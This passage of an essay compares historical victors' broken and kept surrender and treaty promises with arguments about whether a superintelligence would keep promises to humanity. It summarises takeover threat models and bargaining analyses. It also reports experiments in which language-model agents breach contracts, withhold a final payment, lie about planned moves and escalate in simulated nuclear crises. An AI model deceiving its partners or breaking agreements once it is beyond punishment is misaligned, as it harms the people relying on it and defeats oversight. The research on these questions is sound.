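Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister, starved La Rochelle into surrender in October 1628, after most of its people had died or fled. Louis spared the survivors and let them keep their religion, but he pulled down the walls. The remaining Huguenot forces gave up in June 1629. Under the Peace of Alès, Louis pardoned them and confirmed the religious parts of the Edict of Nantes, but took away all their fortresses and political rights. He presented this as an act of grace towards his subjects rather than a bargain with an enemy.

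Richelieu had good reason to keep the terms, because France was soon allied with Protestant Sweden, the Dutch and several German princes against the Habsburgs, and persecuting Huguenots at home would have strained those alliances. The Huguenots later stayed loyal during the Fronde, a revolt by nobles and judges between 1648 and 1653, and in 1652 the young Louis XIV thanked them and confirmed their rights.

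After Louis took personal control of the government in 1661, his officials began to forbid anything that the Edict of Nantes did not expressly allow. They made congregations prove that they had worshipped in the same place in the 1590s, and demolished churches whose members could not produce the documents. In 1679 Louis abolished the mixed courts. From 1681 a child of seven could become a Catholic against its parents' wishes, and officials in Poitou began billeting soldiers on Protestant families until they converted.

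In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, saying it was no longer needed because most Huguenots had become Catholics. Many had converted to get soldiers out of their homes, so he was using the results of earlier breaches to justify the final one. The new edict banned Protestant worship and ordered pastors to convert or leave within fifteen days, but forbade other Protestants to emigrate. It promised to leave the remaining Protestants alone if they did not worship together, but soldiers were soon forcing them to convert too.

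The revocation harmed France. Perhaps 200,000 Huguenots escaped, many of them skilled workers or soldiers who went to work for France's rivals. Louis may have underestimated the harm, or cared more about religious unity. He was also quarrelling with the pope and wanted to show that he was a good Catholic. A truce with Spain and the Holy Roman Empire in 1684 had left him with troops to spare and less need to please Protestant allies.

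The long gap makes it hard to argue that losing the fortresses caused the revocation. For about thirty years, the crown had enough other reasons to tolerate the Huguenots. But without fortresses, the Huguenots had little to protect them when those reasons changed.

### Harsher treaties with Native nations

The United States made so many agreements with Native nations that researchers can trace changes in the terms statistically. Many of the early ones were not surrenders, since the new republic had little money and hardly any army, and feared that Native nations might side with Britain or Spain. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that he would rather send troops against American intruders on Native land than fight a war for the intruders' benefit, because the war would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

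The United States government sometimes enforced its treaties against settlers. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land guaranteed by treaty in the 1780s, but more arrived. After the War of 1812, according to Plains Humanities, the balance of population turned in favour of the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land.

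*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) summarises an attempt to measure how the terms changed. Spirling collected about 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used a computer to compare their wording by shared strings of letters, without needing a list of words chosen in advance. He then placed each document on a scale from mild to harsh according to what it required the Native signatories to give up. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, explain that words such as "peace" and "friendship" were typical of the mild end, and "relinquish" and "reservation" of the harsh end.

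Spirling's *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012) concludes that relative economic and military power mattered much more to treaty terms than the procedure for making treaties. Terms became harsher from the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. Spirling found little sign that Congress changed them when it ended formal treaty-making in 1871 and gave the House of Representatives more say over agreements, though historians had often treated that year as a turning point.

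Spirling measured what the documents required, not whether anyone complied, and he included some that the United States never ratified. His results are still relevant to broken promises because many of the later agreements replaced earlier ones. Carlos and colleagues write that the government often renegotiated after breaking the existing terms, usually to shrink Native territory. Their map shows that land in some modern counties went through as many as five separate transfers or other official actions.

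A study of 1,855 modern counties tested whether nearby settlers increased the pressure on Native nations to give up land. It estimated how the chance of a first land transfer between 1790 and 1871 changed with the number of settlers in neighbouring counties. A transfer was more likely even when a neighbouring county was thinly settled, as we would expect if the gain from breaking or renegotiating a promise rose as settlers approached. However, some settlers may have moved to places where they already expected land to become available, in which case the figures would exaggerate the settlers' effect.

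In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California signed eighteen treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties the next year. Senator John Weller argued against making promises that would probably be broken, since miners would eventually want the reserved land and "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". The nations lost the land anyway, without compensation.

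### The Black Hills

The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, made peace with the United States in 1868 from a much stronger position. They and their allies had spent two years attacking the forts along the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields, and had killed a column of 81 men in one fight. The Treaty of Fort Laramie was therefore not a surrender. The army agreed to abandon the forts, and the Lakota leader Red Cloud refused to sign until it had.

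The treaty set aside what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The land included the Black Hills, which are sacred to the Lakota. No later sale of reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. The government also promised four years of rations to those who settled on the reservation.

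In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills. The United States was in a depression, and thousands of miners set out. At first the army turned some of them back. The government tried to buy the hills, but the Sioux would not accept its price. In November 1875 President Grant met his generals and privately decided that the army would stop keeping miners out, though the official ban remained in place.

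The government then ordered the Lakota living away from the reservation agencies to report there by the end of January 1876. It justified the order by accusing them of raids, and it treated the many who did not come in as hostile. The Lakota destroyed Custer's command at the Little Bighorn in June, but they could not hold out for long against the army, particularly as hunters were wiping out the buffalo.

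Congress refused further rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. The four years of promised food had run out, so in a narrow sense Congress was free to attach conditions. But the Sioux could no longer hunt and had little choice. Even so, only about a tenth of the adult men signed. Congress took the land anyway in February 1877. Plains Humanities cites this as a notable case of consent obtained by fraud and duress.

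The Sioux got good terms in the 1868 treaty because they could still fight when they signed it. Eight years later they depended on government food, and the land had become far more valuable to the government. The forts stayed abandoned, since the army had finished leaving them in 1868, but the Sioux could keep the Black Hills only if the government continued to hold back.

### Whether courts revive old promises

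When Congress stopped making treaties in 1871, it agreed to honour about 368 that the United States had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Native nations could sometimes ask American courts to enforce them. *Indian Canon Originalism* explains that judges are supposed to read these treaties as the Native signatories would have understood them, a special rule that the Supreme Court first announced in 1832. This rule makes arguments like Censorinus's about the word "Carthage" harder to win.

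That rule is of little use if the legislature can cancel the promise. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf tried to stop the government from breaking up a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. An 1867 treaty had required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men, as the Fort Laramie treaty did. Lone Wolf argued that the government had obtained too few signatures and misled some of the signers. The Supreme Court did not examine the complaint. It held that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation and that judges must presume it had acted in "perfect good faith". Settlers had taken up much of the land by then.

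The Sioux brought their first claim for the Black Hills in 1923 and lost it in 1942. Congress passed a law in 1978 that let the courts hear the case again, and in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the government had taken the hills without fair payment. It upheld an award of about $105 million, made up of the land's 1877 value of $17.1 million plus interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and the unclaimed fund has since grown to well over $1 billion.

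*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) went further by enforcing part of the promise itself. The United States had forced the Creek Nation out of Alabama in the 1830s and guaranteed it a new home in what became Oklahoma. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, argued that the state had no right to prosecute him for crimes committed there. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. The majority wrote that it would "hold the government to its word" because Congress had never clearly abolished the reservation, although it had broken many promises to the Creeks and divided most of their land into private plots.

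The ruling covered an area that includes most of Tulsa, but it dealt with criminal jurisdiction, and landowners kept their property. Two years later, in another Oklahoma case, the Court let states prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Congress could still abolish the Creek reservation. The Creeks recovered an important right mainly because nineteenth-century politicians had never explicitly taken it away.

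### Quebec and Montreal, 1759–74

Britain, by contrast, gave conquered Catholics in Canada more than it had promised them. The terms for Quebec in September 1759 guaranteed free worship only until Britain and France settled who would own the colony. At Montreal a year later, the French governor proposed fifty-five articles and General Amherst answered each one. He agreed that Catholics could worship freely and keep their property. But he left the British king to decide whether priests could compel people to pay tithes, and he refused to let the French king keep choosing the bishop.

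The promises made to Quebec's Catholics looked fragile. In the peace treaty of 1763, Britain allowed Catholic worship only as far as its own laws permitted, which were still hostile to Catholics. The government planned to introduce English law and encourage the Church of England, and it expected Protestant settlers to arrive from the older colonies. Quebec's Catholics might in time have lost what they had been promised, as Catholics in Ireland had.

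Few settlers came. In the early 1770s there were perhaps 90,000 French-speaking Canadians and only two or three thousand English-speaking Protestants, many of them merchants. The governors had hardly any troops and relied on priests and landowners to keep order. James Murray avoided calling an assembly in which only Protestants could have sat, and in 1766 the British let a new Catholic bishop take office. Murray's successor, Guy Carleton, told London that the population would always be mainly French Canadian.

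The Quebec Act of 1774 confirmed freedom of worship and gave priests the legal right to collect tithes from Catholics, which Amherst had refused to guarantee. Catholics could now hold office after taking an oath that did not require them to deny their faith. The act also restored French civil law.

Unrest in the thirteen colonies made Canadian loyalty more valuable, although officials had been working on the policy before the crisis became acute. The policy had mixed results. When American forces invaded in 1775, the clergy supported Britain, but most ordinary Canadians stayed neutral. The Americans recruited at most about a thousand of them.

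British attitudes to Catholics had softened since 1691, and in 1766 the pope had stopped recognising the exiled Stuarts as kings. These changes probably helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the penal laws were still in force in Ireland in 1774. Irish Protestants owned most of the land and had their own parliament, so they had the motive and the power to keep Catholics down. The Protestant merchants in Quebec wanted an assembly for much the same purpose but did not get one.

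In 1713, Britain promised the Acadians, French-speaking Catholics in Nova Scotia, that they could keep their religion, and those who stayed were able to keep their farms. In 1755, as another war with France was beginning, Britain started deporting them because they would not swear an unconditional oath of allegiance. Settlers from New England later took over much of their land. At Montreal, Amherst promised not to deport the Canadians but specifically excluded the Acadians from that promise.

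Three days before Montreal surrendered, Murray gave the Huron-Wendat people near Quebec a short document that guaranteed their religion and customs. More than two centuries later, in *R. v. Sioui* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that it was a treaty and still in force. The court upheld the acquittal of four brothers who had camped, cut trees and lit fires in a provincial park for traditional purposes, so honouring the promise in that case required very little of the government.

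### Promises performed once

| Agreement | Performed once | Meant to last |
|---|---|---|
| Granada, 1491 | Passage to North Africa: many left, including Boabdil | Muslim worship: nearly eight years |
| Limerick, 1691 | Soldiers' passage to France: largely complete in three months | Catholic worship: Parliament dropped the article after six years |
| Alès, 1629 | Surrender of the remaining rebels without punishment: kept | Protestant worship: fifty-six years |
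| Fort Laramie, 1868 | Removal of the forts: complete within months | Possession of the Black Hills: less than nine years |
| Montreal, 1760 | French troops' passage home: complete within months | Catholic worship: widened in 1774 and never withdrawn |

The comparison is slightly biased against the promises in the last column, because they had far longer to fail. The French crown tolerated Protestant worship for more than half a century before banning it in 1685, while William had to let the Jacobites leave only once. The long-term promises would look better if failures were measured per year.

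The promises in the middle column survived even when they were hard to keep, as when William gave up a chance to hold 14,000 enemy soldiers. The people who had made these promises were generally still in charge when they fell due, and could remember what they had received in return. Parliament in 1704 and Louis XIV in 1685, by contrast, had inherited agreements that others had made to solve problems that no longer existed.

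How quickly the victor carries out the terms matters too. The promise to send Dupont's army home from Bailén also needed only one voyage, but the prisoners waited for months while the Spanish authorities changed their minds. Until it sails, a garrison promised passage depends on the victor's continuing goodwill, much as a religious minority does.

People who leave under such a promise can also weaken those who stay. The 14,000 soldiers who sailed from Ireland were the only Catholic army there, and the nobles who left Granada were the people best able to negotiate with the crown or lead a revolt. Both victors let people leave as promised, and those departures made it safer to break the terms promised to everyone who stayed.

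## Arguments over whether a far more powerful AI would keep its promises

If a superintelligence promised to leave people their lives, their property or a share of its wealth, and people later became unable to stop it, it would be in much the same position as a besieger already inside the walls. But it might lack a human victor's scruples and might not need anything the defeated could supply. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so writers who disagree about what it would do have to argue from theory, simple models and history.

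### Why an early promise might not last

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI that is indifferent to people but still weak enough for them to shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not make such a deal, because the AI would have no reason to keep its promise afterwards.

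Human victors have sometimes kept their word when nobody could punish a breach. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this kind of honour as an evolutionary accident. A good reputation helped our ancestors, but its benefits lay far in the future, and natural selection could produce a general dislike of lying and cheating more easily than an instinct to be honest only when reputation was at stake. Developers train AIs by a different process, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the same general dislike, since a capable AI could work out when honesty benefits it.

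Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training an AI on examples of kept promises would solve the problem. The AI might learn a distorted version of the lesson, much as human appetites that evolved to aid survival now lead people to eat ice cream. A young AI might also make a promise sincerely but feel no obligation to keep it once it matured. They compare this to how few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four, but warn against taking the comparison too far.

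If they are right about honour, even the encouraging cases in history are weak evidence about AI. Saladin's refusal to seize the patriarch's treasure may have come from human instincts or religion, with no counterpart in a machine.

Nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its promises. Yudkowsky and Soares compare its position with that of the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. In game theory terms, the Europeans thought they were playing the last round, when a cheat has no retaliation to fear. United States treaties broadly fit this account, since their terms became harsher as the country grew stronger. But in their footnotes Yudkowsky and Soares admit that European factions mostly kept some of their deals, and that many rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously. They attribute this to how much people vary in their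 sense of honour, so it does not make them more hopeful about AI.

Their last argument applies even to an AI that would gain from an honest bargain. Suppose a reckless developer is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and a more cautious laboratory's AI. The cautious laboratory's AI badly wants a deal and may even be able to bind itself, but people cannot tell whether it has done so or is lying or mistaken. A shorter page of the supplement, *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, concludes that people would treat betrayers and dealkeepers alike, so an AI would gain nothing by being a dealkeeper.

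Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car has a more than 80 per cent chance of working. But a dealer who sees that the buyer knows nothing about cars will offer a broken one, however many of the cars on the lot work.

In theory, agents that understand each other well enough can escape this problem. In 2014 MIRI researchers described tournaments between programs that could read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and any two FairBots cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences might make deals with one another in a similar way. People could not make such deals unless they learned to read an AI well enough to predict what it would do once it became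 a superintelligence.

An eighteenth-century governor could ask how the besieger had treated the last town that surrendered. The first people to deal with a superintelligence would have no earlier case to judge by, and if it had behaved well while it was weak, that might only have been because it was weak.

The argument that a far more powerful AI would break its promises depends on the assumption that any concern for people or promises it gained in training would not survive in a useful form. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to fail as the AIs become superintelligent. They support this mainly by analogy with evolution, which is suggestive but cannot show how much of the concern would survive. Even a little might be enough if the AI gave up almost nothing by keeping its promise.

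### What people could still bargain with

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what terms a self-interested AI would accept, with no role for honour. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni's model builds on Fearon and Powell's work on why a stronger side cannot bind itself, but it compares a peaceful bargain with life before AI, where most earlier work compared peace with war. The weaker party can be worse off under a peaceful bargain than if the two had never met.

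In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People can influence the AI's offer in two ways. They may supply labour or infrastructure that it needs, or they may be able to damage it if talks fail. An AI that does not care about people will agree to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

h < (1 − I) + C

Here h is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before. I is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output it could produce without people. C is the loss it would suffer from a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

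Before AI, people had all the resources. If AI makes those resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI that could produce only 70 per cent of its output without people would rather leave them that tenth than lose the other 30 per cent of its output. A fully independent AI gains nothing from people's cooperation. It will leave them a tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output in a conflict, so it would refuse if people could do only 5 per cent damage.

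Meeting the condition makes a good bargain possible for people but does not guarantee one. A patient AI that can act quickly and hold out for its preferred terms needs to offer people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they would have if talks broke down. That could be far less than they had before AI. Carthage's envoys were in a similarly weak bargaining position once they had handed over the catapults.

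Mohseni assumes that both sources of leverage shrink as AI improves. Suppose people could destroy a fifth of an AI's output. If its output grows tenfold and the damage they can do stays the same, C falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the AI will no longer leave them a tenth. But if AI has also made resources a hundred times as productive for people, they need only a hundredth, and the same threat is enough. The result depends on whether people's needs shrink as fast as the share of output they can destroy. Mohseni expects that they won't, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

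In the model, people also have a reason to halt an AI's growth while they can, much as a declining state may start a preventive war, even if both sides would gain from continuing. A believable promise would preserve those gains. Mohseni therefore recommends building any device that could hold an AI to future terms while people can still halt it, since later they would have to negotiate for the device from a weaker position. The device would also have to work on an AI that might outwit whoever enforces it.

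Mohseni concedes that people would keep what they had if an AI could meet all its goals without touching anything of theirs. The gloomier conclusion therefore depends on the AI wanting people's resources, which it would if more resources always helped it meet its goals. It could get them without attacking, by outbidding people for land and energy.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Some economists and lawyers think a powerful AI would have good reasons to restrain itself. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that no government can punish. It cares only about making paperclips and wants the zinc people produce. He considers three situations, each worse for people than the one before.

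If there are rival superintelligences, people can flee from one that takes too much. Suppose an AI that seizes everything gets 100 tonnes of zinc this year but only 20 in each later year, because people leave. If it takes a moderate amount instead, it gets 60 every year. It gives up 40 tonnes now to gain 40 in each later year, so it will restrain itself if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

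The same calculation can still protect people who have nowhere to go. An AI that controls them permanently has a stake in their output, and people who have lost everything produce less. Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat. He expects it to be patient, since a digital mind can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. By the same logic, it might enslave people and keep them healthy so that they produce more.

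In the third situation, the AI will deal with people only once, so it has no stake in their future. People respond by producing only what they need to live. That leaves no zinc for the AI to steal, so it pays them in advance to make more. This case is the least useful for judging an AI's promises, because the AI pays first and people make the promise. Thompson also gives the AI no way to force them to work.

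In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose creating similar incentives through law by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They do not expect a general peace agreement to work, because if an AI broke it and destroyed or disempowered humanity, no court would remain to hear the case. Surrender terms have much the same weakness. Salib and Goldstein hope instead for many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a new vaccine, which ordinary courts could enforce one at a time.

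In their illustrative figures, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, and if both sides attack, each gets 1,000. A small trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than it could have gained by attacking. This result depends on the AI's patience. If the AI values each trade 0.06 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 5,000, the same as a successful attack, so it has no reason to prefer trade. With one trade a day, that discount is about 20 per cent a year, and a patient AI would have a lower one.

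A more serious problem is that the game ends after an attack, whereas a real AI could go on producing with everything it had taken. It would gain more from peace only if people would add more to its future output than their resources would add without them. Even in the model, each side will attack if it expects the other to, so trade requires each to trust the other not to attack, as well as a large enough profit.

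Both proposals therefore need people to keep supplying something that AIs want. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might clean a server hall faster than a person but still pay the person to do it, because the AI can do more valuable work designing chips. Salib and Goldstein argue that such bargains could become more valuable as AIs improve, because the time an AI saves is worth more.

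But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage people can live on. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* points out that sufficiently cheap and capable AI would drive the price of labour towards zero. If running another copy of the AI costs less than feeding the cleaner, the AI has no reason to hire the cleaner. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

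Competition between AIs does not remove this difficulty. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs offer people no more than human help is worth to them, so the highest offer approaches zero as that value does. Competition among people can also hurt them. If an AI can get the same help from several groups, they undercut one another until none does better than it would without a deal. Only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere keep much bargaining power. These might be a few owners of computer chips or data centres, who may not share their gains with everyone else.

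Salib and Goldstein concede that the most capable AIs might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Trade could also fail with less capable AIs if they were short of something people need to live, such as energy. A reader of an online introduction to *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much would depend on whether people kept an advantage in producing some goods. But Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it stopped gaining from trade, and their proposal is mainly for AIs whose abilities fall within a wide range around human level.

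Thompson also briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, and suggests that people could pay it to limit pollution or other harmful side effects. But if it wanted nothing they had, it is hard to see what they could pay it with. People who relied on these incentives would be in much the same position as Khurshah, whom the Mongols treated well while he could still deliver castles.

### Whether AIs would protect property for their own sake

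Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AIs owned property, each would worry that seizing human wealth might set a precedent for seizing its own. People could then live on rents and investments even if nobody wanted to hire them.

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska's wealth, which he estimates at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could change the constitution and would easily win a civil war. Part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. He points to Russia after 1918, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops, then had to retreat from these policies within a few years.

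This protection works only if AIs regard human property and their own as parts of the same system. Assadi names three ways this could fail. One AI might become so powerful that it did not have to worry about the others. A group of AIs might coordinate well enough to divide up human wealth without fearing one another. Or AIs might adopt the simple rule that only AIs can own property. He expects AIs to join the economy gradually, which would make all three less likely. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a rapid takeoff, in which AIs improve their own software fast enough to leave everyone else behind.

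A rule that protects only the powerful has plenty of precedents. The United States took the Black Hills without making white landowners doubt their own titles. Parliament broke the Exeter articles partly to protect the property of those who had bought Stawell's estate. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of the Scramble for Africa, in which European states divided the continent by negotiating among themselves. Some Africans could play these rivals off against one another for a time, but the rivals still agreed on borders at Africans' expense. This is also a problem for Thompson's hope that people could flee from one AI to another.

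Assadi answers that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule until 1948. He thinks Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees and other nations was a mistake even from the United States' point of view, because it made other Native nations less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. But this harm came from Native nations that could still fight. Assadi's argument depends on settlers having begun to fear for their own farms, which the example does not show. It is better evidence that a good reputation helps a conqueror deal with people who have yet to surrender, and a superintelligence might have no such people left to deal with.

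His most worrying example is Tasmania, where British colonists killed much of the Aboriginal population in the nineteenth century and exiled the survivors. He considers it the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conqueror's interests. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one and the two share no institutions, and that people should bring AIs into their legal system early.

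In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett also expects AIs to work within the law. He thinks AIs that do not share human goals would campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade for property instead of overthrowing governments by force. He argues that people might well end up better off, because specialisation and large-scale production create wealth.

The case for compromise rests largely on Fearon's point that war destroys things both sides value. Salib and Goldstein apply this point to AI, but it offers little to people facing an AI that is sure to win. If war would destroy only 1 per cent of all resources, such an AI would have no selfish reason to leave people more than 1 per cent. Powell's model sets the same kind of limit for a disarmed garrison.

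Barnett's view therefore depends on AIs having much to lose by overthrowing the law, which is more plausible if many AIs of similar strength have a stake in it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons for doubt even about AIs with broadly human abilities. Both sides may misjudge who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If those capabilities are growing quickly, neither side can trust today's bargain to last. The two sides may also struggle to agree on limits to a war, since an AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, and so less reason to spare its enemy's. Goldstein suggests measuring capabilities better, capping their growth and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions.

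People could fare badly even if AIs obeyed the law. Property rights protect only what people own, and billions of people own very little. As Mohseni's point about outbidding suggests, someone could still legally own a house and be unable to afford food or electricity. Promises to spare human lives would therefore need to cover more than killing and theft.

### What it would cost to spare people

If a superintelligence needed nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them or from other AIs, people would have to hope that it cared about them at least a little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even minimal concern for humanity would prevent extinction or mistreatment if sparing people took trivially few resources and posed no risk to the superintelligence. People might then survive but lose control of the future.

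Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, objects that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do so. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about 0.000000045 per cent. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily spare the money, but he will not send it to everyone who asks. The example shows that a low cost is not enough to make someone give, but not that an AI with some concern for people would refuse, since rich people do give money to causes they care about.

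The sunlight figure may also understate how much an AI would give up by sparing people. People need a habitable planet, and an AI would probably start building on the same one. Housing eight billion people at the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 per square kilometre, would take roughly 4 per cent of the world's land. Farming now uses about 44 per cent of habitable land, and better technology could reduce that, but only over time. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers an industrial expansion so large that it boils the oceans or takes apart the living world for energy and materials. Keeping people alive would then mean slowing the expansion or moving them somewhere safe.

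An AI's loss from sparing people can also be measured as a delay. If its economy doubles every year and depends on the resources it starts with, leaving people a fixed tenth of those resources puts it about eight weeks behind. That delay is trivial for an AI with billions of years ahead of it and no competitors, but in a race with other AIs it might decide who wins. Competition, which Thompson hopes will protect people, could therefore increase the loss from sparing them just when the AIs are deciding whether to do it.

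How much an AI would have to care about people depends on what else it could do with the resources. In Mohseni's model, alignment is the weight that an AI's decisions give to human welfare, with the rest going to its own goal. Suppose again that the AI is fully independent and that people need a tenth of all resources. If the AI can produce 10 units of whatever it wants from the whole stock, it must give human welfare a weight of at least 61 per cent for people to be better off than before AI. If it can produce 1,000 units, the minimum is above 99 per cent. The exact percentages depend on the units chosen for each side's welfare, but in any fixed units the required weight rises towards 100 per cent as the AI becomes able to produce more.

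This result assumes that the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing faster than people's needs shrink. If resources became more productive for people as quickly as they did for the AI, the minimum in this example would stay at 61 per cent. An AI whose goal could be fully satisfied might leave people alone with much less concern for them, or none, because it would lose little by doing so. Mohseni attributes a version of this argument to Barnett and accepts it for people who care only about what they consume. But people may also want the power to correct the AI, and the better their corrections work, the more an AI with its own goals has to give up by accepting them.

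Mohseni sets a demanding standard in these calculations by asking whether people would be better off than before AI. A promise merely to spare their lives could require the AI to give up much less. Defenders who kept their lives and lost everything else often thought the bargain worth making, and an AI that cared only slightly about people might keep such a promise while refusing them a tenth of the world.

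Even an AI that cared enough would have to compete with AIs that did not. Suppose AIs that honour the promise leave people a tenth of their resources, and the others leave nothing. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the second group grows faster unless someone penalises it. If monitors catch half of the cheats and take 15 per cent of their resources, cheats lose 7.5 per cent on average, less than the 10 per cent they save by cheating. The monitors would have to take more than 20 per cent to stop the cheats from spreading. Without such penalties, the promise could fail even if every AI that made it kept its word, because those AIs would control a shrinking share of the world.

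## Which of the historical reasons could bind an AI

Human victors who kept their word usually had some reason beyond the agreement itself, such as other towns to capture, officers with scruples or lenders to impress. An AI might have none of these reasons, or might have them in a different form. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have begun to test whether AI agents, meaning language models that take actions on their own, keep agreements when they would gain by breaking them.

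### Reputation and the last payment

A selfish superintelligence would protect its reputation only while it had to deal with parties who could refuse it, such as another AI or people it did not yet control. Those parties would also have to learn of a breach and connect it to the right AI. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that people can easily create and delete AI agents and run them remotely, and suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it could build a record, as sellers do in online marketplaces.

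Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, simulated a catering business in which payments and deliveries alternated over eleven weeks. They tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol on 180 ready-made contracts and told them to maximise their own returns. Against a program that kept the contract until the model broke it, the models broke it in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

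As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate, although it complied on 83 per cent of its turns. It typically paid until the supplier had delivered everything, then withheld the last payment. A besieger with no more towns to take is in the same position, since F is zero. The gain was modest, with GPT-5.6-Sol averaging 366 points, against 344 for a program that broke the contract only if its partner did.

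Bad luck with prices and spoilage caused some of the breaches, but the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to be the first to cheat, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. A superintelligence might have no prospect of future business with the other party.

Repeated dealings do not always make agents more cooperative. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five for ten rounds of six different games. Each agent made a private plan, announced a move and then chose what to do. Depending on the game, Claude broke between 0 and 62 per cent of its announcements, and Llama between 10 and 99 per cent. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had planned over 90 per cent of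 the breaches before announcing their moves.

In one game, diners split a bill equally, so anyone who ordered the expensive dish passed most of the extra cost to the others. In groups made up only of Claude agents, every agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. They had become honest but no more generous, like a besieger who stops making false offers of terms.

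An agent can also exploit a good reputation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which models announced each move before making it. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more dangerous moves. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear strike, and a random accident built into the simulation turned the strike into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear weapons. These announcements were warnings to an enemy rather than promises, but people who watched a weak AI keep small promises would have just as much trouble predicting what it would do when the stakes were high.

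### Norms that come from training

An AI might keep its word because training had given it something like a sense of honour. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this sense would survive in a superintelligence. It would protect people only if it held when keeping a promise conflicted with the AI's other goals and nobody could punish a breach.

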